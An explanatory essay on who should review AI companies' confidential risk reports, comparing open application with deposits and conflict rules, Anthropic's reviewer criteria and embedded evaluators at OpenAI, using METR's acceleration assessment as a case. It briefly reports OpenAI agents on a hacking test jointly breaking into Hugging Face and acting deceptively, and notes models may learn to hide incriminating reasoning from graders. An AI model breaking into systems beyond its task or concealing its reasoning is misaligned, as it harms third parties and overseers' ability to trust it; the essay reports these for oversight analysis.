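# Choosing outside reviewers for confidential AI risk information: deposits, independence rules and security clearances

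## Why confidential AI risk reviews depend on who the reviewer is

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have information about the dangers of those systems that nobody outside has, including test results for unreleased models, records of incidents, and figures on how fast their own research is moving. They will not publish all of this, but some show part of it to a reviewer, an outside person or group that receives non-public information to judge the company's risks and then tells the public what it concludes. A reviewer who checks the company's claims or practices against a stated standard is called an auditor.

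There are three main views on who should choose the reviewers. Some people would let any group apply and admit those that pass published tests. Others would leave the choice to the company, because the secrets belong to it. Others would have a government or another overseer license or assign reviewers. The choice matters largely because readers mostly can't check a confidential review for themselves, since the company is withholding the evidence they would need.

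### What a risk report contains, and what companies take out

A review often starts from a risk report, a company's account of the evidence on how dangerous its AI systems are and how it limits the danger. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes what a good report would contain. It would cover whether the company kept its own commitments on catastrophic risk, as well as any model misbehavior, security breaches, and mistakes that would be more serious if repeated with a stronger model. It would also include interviews with staff about the risks they see and list the dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

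Redwood Research prefers a risk report to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Someone writing a safety case looks for reasons to call the model safe, and the company would very likely continue even if the argument failed. One objection is that developers ought to carry the burden of proof, and that asking only for evidence relieves them of it. Redwood Research agrees that developers should carry the burden but expects that, in practice, requiring safety cases would produce bad ones. A risk report doesn't have to conclude how high the risk is, so its readers have to judge that themselves, and the public reads a shortened version.

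Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes these long documents periodically. The one for August 2026 ran to 186 pages by the count of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who called almost all of it meaningfully new (*Anthropic Risk Report*). The company removes some material from the public version, and these removals are called redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. There are also privacy and legal reasons, since staff interviews and user conversations can identify people, and a company may owe its customers confidentiality under contract.

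Redwood Research proposes keeping redactions narrow. An AI company would publish a redaction policy covering key intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and possibly very dangerous information. It would flag every redaction that hides something readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers would then check the redactions against the policy and tell the public whether key evidence is missing.

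For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. In a later review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined each of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found the labels broadly fair, but noted that one of the four passages labelled intellectual property was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

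Counting redactions can mislead, however, because evidence can also be left out without a redaction to show readers where the gap is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to check in the section on automated research. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had left out or summarised, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not examine whether leaving it out was appropriate.

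### Producing facts and judging evidence

Reviewers do two different jobs, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" in his notes on third-party risk assessment. Fact generation produces new observations, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's servers. Evidence analysis means reading the company's own test results and judging whether they justify calling the risk low. Shlegeris finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing don't separate the two, which may require very different skills. He also suspects that, when the risks are greatest, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. An overall assessor would then work several steps away from most of the observations, and would gain little from sharing an employer with the people who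 test the servers' security.

Shlegeris also sorts past projects by whose information stays hidden from the reader. Four of his examples:

| Project | The reviewer's job | Whose information stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Producing facts | The reviewer's |
| Attempts to break into a company's systems, at its request | Producing facts | The company's |
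| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Judging evidence | The company's |
| Redwood Research's review of how OpenAI trains its models' written reasoning | Judging evidence | Nobody's |

Shlegeris tests whether a reader can follow a review by asking whether its conclusion rests on facts that the review leaves out. If a security tester writes that she got into a server in two days, the reader has to trust that she isn't lying, but can decide independently what the fact means. If she writes only that, based on private facts, the company's security looks adequate, the reader also has to trust her standard for "adequate", her effort and her assumptions. Shlegeris calls this second practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to find a better word.

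Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes the same distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not outright lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. One of her reasons is that when an evaluator publishes its evidence and methods, outsiders can tell whether it did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Outsiders can't make that check if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

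A reviewer's verdict also carries less information than it seems to, because it can leave out what the reviewer thought of the developer's evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model. It found that the evidence in the report did not establish the claim, because the staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

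### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

All of this applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. The answer matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause.

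METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. They interviewed about fifteen employees and read internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither sought nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. In Shlegeris's terms this was mainly evidence analysis, because Anthropic had done most of the measuring and METR had to work out what the measurements meant.

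Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

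Part of the basis for this is public. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. A reader with only the public numbers could therefore argue that the score has risen hardly any faster than before, or nearly three times as fast.

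METR moved towards two partly because of evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details on bottlenecks and forecasts are a particular problem. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind this finding, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, singles out as important.

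The hidden evidence needed interpretation, which makes METR's review harder to accept on trust. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", a line that Brinsa quotes.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The defence has some merit, because publishing a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help others speed it up and so add to the risk under review. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would offer the same defence, and only someone who has read the redacted passages can tell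 which explanation fits better.

A reviewer who reads both the public and private versions of a risk report can catch things that the public cannot. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but added that those models had plausibly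 crossed the company's early warning threshold. A less attentive reviewer might have accepted the public wording, and readers would have had no way to notice.

People acted on METR's judgment. Cotra, who had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted text, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), wrote that many people now expected faster progress. He inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was free to publish. That inference is reasonable if METR is competent and has no reason to slant its conclusions. The same arguments from an unknown reviewer would have been much weaker evidence.

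### Four qualities a reviewer needs

The METR case suggests that readers rely on the reviewer's competence and commitment. The reviewer has to know that a benchmark trend can shift from 1.9 to 1.4 when the set of models changes, and how to interpret the change. The work also takes weeks, and the reviewer has to keep asking for what is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR told its readers so. Such openness can hurt the reviewer. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

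Reviewers need to be independent, meaning that they have no stake that could bias their judgment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Reviewers also need to keep the material secure, because a leak would do the damage that the redactions were meant to prevent. Redwood Research's proposal for open selection includes similar tests, with a large deposit or a number of signatures as possible evidence of commitment. Anthropic also lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators.

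A reviewer that has one of these qualities may lack the others. A research team from a rival AI company could probably read Anthropic's training data better than any nonprofit, and might guard it just as well from outsiders, but Anthropic would have the most reason to keep that team out. METR has rare expertise but has had security problems. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and put more money into security. Three months after the second incident, its staff were working inside Anthropic on an analysis that few other groups could have done.

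## Reviewers chosen by open application under published tests

METR could work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published on 22 September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sketches a way for outside groups to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. He offers it as a possible extension of his main proposal and says he isn't confident about the details.

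Several outside groups would read a mostly unredacted risk report, and any group could apply to be one of them. Whoever ran the selection would use criteria that outsiders can read and check, and would look for groups that care about the issue but see it from a wide range of perspectives. Greenblatt doesn't say who would run it. He discusses both voluntary and government-required risk reports, and open applications could work for either. Even a company that ran its own selection would have less freedom than it has now, because a rejected applicant that met the published tests could show that the company had broken its own rules.

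Greenblatt was fairly sympathetic to delaying the full version of risk-report transparency until AI made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could do the job of some entry-level technical employees. Until then, he wanted companies to run pilots, in which they might at first keep full rights over the information. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, suggests that the first threshold may have been met. The comparison is rough, though, because METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, while Greenblatt's threshold concerns algorithms.

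### What the reviewers would do

The reviewers would check the work of the team that wrote the report and add their own notes. They would ask for any further information they needed, then say whether they had enough to address each concern, assuming that the company had told them the truth. They would also comment on the level of risk given the redacted material, though Greenblatt thinks this matters less if the company has redacted only unimportant things. The company could respond before publication. Greenblatt would ideally have an outside team write the risk report too, with an employee's access but no place in the company's management.

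Reviewers would check the redactions against the company's policy. They would also say publicly whether each removal was reasonable, because a company could follow its policy and still remove the number readers need most.

In May 2026, Redwood reviewed a draft in which OpenAI explained why a training mistake had probably done little harm. In some training runs, the AI graders that scored OpenAI's models could see the models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning), the draft lacked crucial information, and OpenAI staff then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions. They left out the scale of the training, which is commercially sensitive. The review calls this the most important fact missing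 from OpenAI's post, because nobody can tell whether weak pressure on the reasoning did damage without knowing how long it lasted. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion anyway.

METR (2025) had done similar work on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. It obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In both cases the company had chosen the reviewer.

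### The three tests

Greenblatt offers these as possible criteria for admitting a group:

- The group gives "some costly signal of interest in doing this review". It puts down a large deposit, collects some number of signatures, or has an appointment from a government that meets some criteria.
- The group is unconflicted. It doesn't come from an AI company and has no other financial conflict. Perhaps the individuals involved also sign a contract that no AI company will pay them for the next five years.
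- The group can show that it will be secure enough and won't leak key information. Security clearances, by which a government decides that someone may receive classified information, could possibly be enough.

A costly signal is an act that is less of a burden for a committed group than for an uncommitted one. Greenblatt doesn't say how large the deposit should be or when a group would lose it. He also leaves open whether the five-year ban would cover only direct pay. He would exclude AI companies because their staff might take a competitor's algorithmic secrets, so the rule protects the company under review as well as the public.

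### A round with six applicants

Greenblatt suggests that the organiser could use the costly signal either to take a fixed number of groups with the highest scores or to admit every group above a threshold. The table applies both methods to six invented applicants, with two places under the first and a minimum deposit of $500,000 under the second. A group has to pass the conflict and security tests before its deposit counts.

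| Applicant | Deposit | Unconflicted | Secure | Two highest | $500,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team from a rival AI company | $5 million | No | Yes | Out | Out |
| Technology institute funded by retailers and banks | $3 million | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Trade union federation | $1 million | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Consumer campaign | $800,000 | Yes | No | Out | Out |
| AI safety nonprofit | $600,000 | Yes | Yes | Out | In |
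| University computer security lab | $100,000 | Yes | Yes | Out | Out |

Whether the safety nonprofit gets a place depends on the rule. If there are only two places, it loses to the union, and the union would lose its place if another group offered $2 million. With a minimum deposit, no applicant can push out another, and each knows in advance how much it has to raise. But the company can't predict how many groups will read its secrets, since three qualify here and twenty might qualify next time.

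Ranking also requires a common scale. If the union brought 200,000 signatures instead of money, the organiser would have to decide how many dollars a signature is worth. A government appointment is even harder to rank, since a group either has one or doesn't. A threshold mostly avoids this problem because the organiser can set a separate minimum for each kind of signal. The university lab fails under both ranking and a threshold, though it may well understand the report best.

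### Why open the places to anyone

Greenblatt argues for outside reviewers partly because he thinks it's easier to criticise a company for refusing a specific outside group than for how it picks an internal team, whose members the public may not know. He doesn't think it obvious that an unconflicted outsider is much better than a company's own staff, at least at companies with fairly strong safety teams. A company that chooses its own reviewers can avoid refusing a critic by never inviting one. Under open application, it has to admit a critic who passes the published tests or visibly turn them away.

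Greenblatt has since been an outside reviewer himself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test worked together to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who was contracting with METR, for a total of six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Their report was to answer seven specific questions. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information from the report.

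Readers did criticise these terms in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation*. One complained that the team was far too small and could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Another praised the reviewers' work but criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while keeping control of the text. OpenAI had allowed dates from 26 June, although the first reader and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) both gave the range as 7 to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read came from that later week. OpenAI did widen the reviewers' access, inviting them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. But it did so before the report came out, so public criticism can't have been the cause. Greenblatt is probably right that restricting a named outsider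 attracts complaints, but it is less clear whether the complaints change what companies do.

The same investigation better supports a different argument, that reviewers who need a company's goodwill may go easier on it. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A group that had won its place under published tests would have less to fear from annoying a company. Some groups already depend less on companies' goodwill. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with AI developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

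A company also has more reason to want a friendly reviewer when it has something serious to hide. After METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, one forum commenter thought this kind of process could give a reasonably accurate picture for now, but that a company choosing a biased reviewer would be a particularly large threat once risks and pressure were higher. A company would find it much harder to secure only friendly reviewers if there were several, chosen under published tests.

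Several reviewers may also notice things that a single reviewer would miss. METR spent months gathering confidential answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report. In July 2026 a METR staff member wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that for months only "a tiny silo at METR" could see and discuss everything. Many new considerations came up once the companies had finished redacting and METR could talk to a wider range of peers. Admitting other groups from the start would have raised some of these earlier, as long as the reviewers could talk to each other, which Greenblatt's sketch doesn't cover.

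*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a broader case for outside evaluators, based on their scale, diversity and independence. The diversity argument applies well to confidential reviews, since developers' staff often come from very different places and backgrounds from the people AI harms most. The scale argument doesn't apply, because no company will show an unredacted risk report to the thousands of people who can test a public model.

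### More readers and more leaks

Each additional group of reviewers makes a leak more likely. If each group had a 2 percent chance of leaking during a review, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 percent with three groups and about 11 percent with six.

Greenblatt guesses that the outsiders most likely to work inside a company would leak less than its employees do, even if the company irrationally believes the opposite. If so, a few reviewers would add little to the company's existing risk of leaks. But his guess was about the likely candidates, and an open application round would also bring in groups that nobody at the company knows. Discreet people can also have weak computer security, as the two near-misses at METR in 2026 showed.

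The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone can keep these secrets very well. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* imagines a deal between the United States and China to keep AI development safe. In one version, AI researchers work behind a physical security boundary with auditors inside. The only things allowed out are partly redacted reports, trained models going to the datacenters that run them, and the researchers themselves. The group guesses that about 47 percent of algorithmic progress would still leak, mainly through researchers going in and out, compared with 67 percent if nearly all research were public. The group says it has no security expertise, and its scenario is very different from a company's risk report today. But if ordinary staff movement is the main source of leaks, keeping outside reviewers out protects secrets less than it seems to.

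The group then recommends publishing almost everything. It thinks sharing secrets with more experts would help, but only if governments chose the right ones. Open application is a less drastic way to address that worry, because published tests leave less to the selector's judgment.

### Companies may write less down

A company that expects critics to read its internal evidence may produce less of it. Greenblatt raises this problem in a footnote about outsiders who work inside a company. He says staff could rationally worry that anything they share internally about risks or bad practices will end up in a report that makes the company look bad. He calls this the company "burying its head in the sand" and promises to discuss it, and ways to change the proposal, in a future post on the downsides of transparency. Redwood Research's blog listed no recognisable follow-up by early June 2026, and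 in November the proposal still described it as a future post.

A month before the proposal, Greenblatt warned of a different downside in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (August 2025), which is that staff will rush any task that holds up a release and do it badly. He would prefer something like quarterly reports. That would also suit open application, because an organiser could hardly collect deposits and check security in the last weeks before a launch.

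Companies are already guarded with a single reviewer they know well. When METR sent its questionnaire for the Frontier Risk Report, lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and METR received what Planned Obsolescence calls "a Very Official Response". METR also had to explain in advance how each question related to risk, so it couldn't start with an open-ended request, such as one for a detailed description of a company's training process. A company would presumably be at least as careful with a reviewer that had campaigned against it.

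Comparisons between companies could make this worse. Shlegeris points out that developers have more to lose by sharing information if an assessment makes it easy to rank them, and that METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for ranking. Critics chosen as reviewers at several companies might have no interest in avoiding such comparisons.

The reviewers' right to ask for more information is a partial remedy. They can interview staff about things nobody wrote down, and they can tell the public when they don't have enough to judge a risk. This helps more when documents are missing than when the research was never done. If a company never ran a worrying experiment, reviewers can only point out that the result is missing.

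### Campaigners and competence

Organised groups are good at raising money and collecting signatures, so an open round could fill up with campaigners, whether they want AI development stopped or left alone. Greenblatt hopes for a wide range of perspectives, but none of his tests covers a group's outlook. In the invented round, two institutes with the same backers could have taken both places. An organiser could reserve places for different outlooks, but would then have to judge each applicant's outlook, which would bring back the discretion that published tests are meant to remove. A minimum deposit works better than a ranking here because a campaign can add its own reviewer but can't take anyone else's place.

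Partisan reviewers can be useful, too. A group that thinks the company is reckless will look hard for missing evidence, and one that thinks the fears are overblown will look hard for exaggeration. But they have to be able to publish some of the facts behind their conclusions. Otherwise, if one group says the evidence is alarming and the other says it is reassuring, readers will probably believe whichever group they already agreed with.

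The tests also leave out competence. Greenblatt asks for "relevant expertise" in his main proposal, but not in the criteria for the open places. An organiser could add a fourth test for it, though there is no accepted exam to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of external assessments, or on how assessors should disclose the results.

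The Hugging Face investigation shows the kind of skill reviewers need. The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. One agent described an episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers noticed this and warned their readers, but a less experienced group could have published the misleading version.

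Such work also takes money and access. OpenAI supplied the model use for the investigation, and few applicants could have paid $400,000 for it on top of a large deposit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field in which developers decide who gets access, evaluators are concentrated in well-resourced places, and people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. Without funding for poorer groups, most applicants in an open round would probably come from the organisations that companies already invite.

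## Reviewers chosen by the company under its own criteria

For now, AI companies choose their own outside reviewers. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains its rules for choosing them. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company calls outside review an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. It wants the reviewers' judgments to carry significant weight with the public and its own employees.

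### When Anthropic has to call in a reviewer

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months and to work towards regular outside review of these reports. It has to complete a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also qualify through "dramatic acceleration", but only if the trend also seems likely to steepen further. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

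A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and they can object if they think the public version hides too much.

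The policy requires a review only when both conditions hold, so Anthropic could black out half the evidence in a report without calling in a reviewer if its models fell just short of the threshold. Anthropic also decides whether they fall short. By its public estimate of the speed-up in August 2026, the policy did not require a review, but Anthropic invited METR anyway. If Anthropic had done only what the policy required, METR would not have seen the private figures on which it based its criticism of the public wording.

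The trust can close this gap by requesting a review of all or part of any risk report, though the review may be private. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 added this power on 29 April 2026. The same version gave the trust the right to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

### Whom Anthropic may choose

The policy has three criteria for reviewers. They need significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI models, including the ways such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, such as a reputation to protect, and must have no conflicts of interest involving Anthropic.

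Anthropic's example of a team with poor reasons to be candid is one that relies entirely on further work with Anthropic and its peers for its income, reputation and success. Few serious candidates would fail that test. A nonprofit funded by donations would pass even if it needed the companies' permission to do any of its best work. METR staff have acknowledged that their need for good relationships with companies affected some judgment calls in the Hugging Face investigation, so dependence on access can influence reviewers' judgment even when their funding comes from elsewhere.

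The rule on conflicts is more precise. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a romantic relationship with, or living with anyone at Anthropic. These minimum requirements don't cover friendships or past jobs.

Anthropic's criteria include expertise, which Greenblatt's tests for open places leave out. They have no equivalent of his deposit or proof of security, although reviewers must accept confidentiality obligations. A company may feel it already knows whether a group it has worked with for a year is serious and discreet.

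A bigger difference is that under open application, a group that met the published criteria could cite them to demand a place, or at least an explanation. Under Anthropic's policy, it can only wait to be invited, and Anthropic doesn't have to say whom it considered or why it passed someone over.

### What the reviewers see and when

Anthropic's reviewers can see more than Greenblatt asked for. The company may remove material from their copy only to comply with the law or to protect its legal rights, such as when sharing a document would endanger its right to treat the contents as confidential. It may not remove material just because it is sensitive or might leak. It also expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions.

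Every section has to go to at least one reviewer, but different reviewers can take different sections. That makes sense, since someone who can judge a claim about biological weapons may know little about automated research. But no reviewer has to read the whole report, even though Anthropic's estimate of overall risk depends on how the sections fit together.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. By then the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have normally approved the report and settled any model development or release plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and may later require this. Until it does, a review will influence the next decision more than the current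 one.

In practice the public has waited longer than a month. METR's *Updates* page dates its reviews of two sections of the August report to 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report came out. The 30 days run from when a reviewer receives the report, so these dates don't show that anyone was late. But AI companies can move on to newer models during the wait. METR published a summary of its tests on one, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, before either review came out.

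The reviewers' public comments must cover whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including whether any are relevant to those disagreements. Reviewers cannot reveal confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

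The terms that METR reported for its November review seem to give Anthropic more freedom, since it could redact "any non-public information". METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR's longer assessment of research speed included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

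Companies can also respond to criticism by improving a report after the reviewer has read it. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original because it covered the report as first received. Readers could then see METR's initial objections, including its finding that the evidence didn't support Anthropic's claim.

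### Reviewers who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give embedded reviewers "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would work inside the company and, besides reviewing finished reports, could examine its models and how it trains them. Amodei wanted every frontier AI company to do the same, and compared the idea to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would follow.

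Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team of six METR employees had started work under these terms. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They use company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

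Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would help with the problem of trust because other researchers could rerun them on a released model without seeing anything confidential.

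OpenAI named its own embedded reviewers on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. Each has a separate agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects details of all four.

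| Arrangement | Who selects | Access | What the company can keep out | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | The private report, with only legally necessary redactions | Confidential information | No veto over criticism |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Certain sensitive information | No veto |
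| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records for four months; pre-approved employees | Confidential information; employees' remarks that nobody has confirmed | OpenAI can request a delay |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and records from one large training run | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts for six weeks | Non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay and bars results on internal-only models |
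| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

METR and Goodfire have very different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the help, but work done mainly for a company's engineers gives the public little basis for trusting the company.

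The term "employee-like" also needs some caution. Even at Anthropic, METR did not try out the unreleased models for its assessment of research speed, and Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and thinks it chose four good groups, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge.

### Limits on conversations and publication

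Talking to a company's staff provides some of the most useful evidence about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four reviewers seemed to be allowed to do this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees, she said, "tell you what you're missing". None of the reviewers can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

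Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. An employee who isn't on the list could therefore raise a safety concern with Apollo only with the company's knowledge. OpenAI replied that reviewers can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could perhaps verify this from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting some such rule, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark can look like an official admission.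 But readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and not that the monitoring system had been off.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Only Apollo and OpenAI will know whether OpenAI follows this rule, because a damaging finding about a secret training method would be both unfavourable and confidential.

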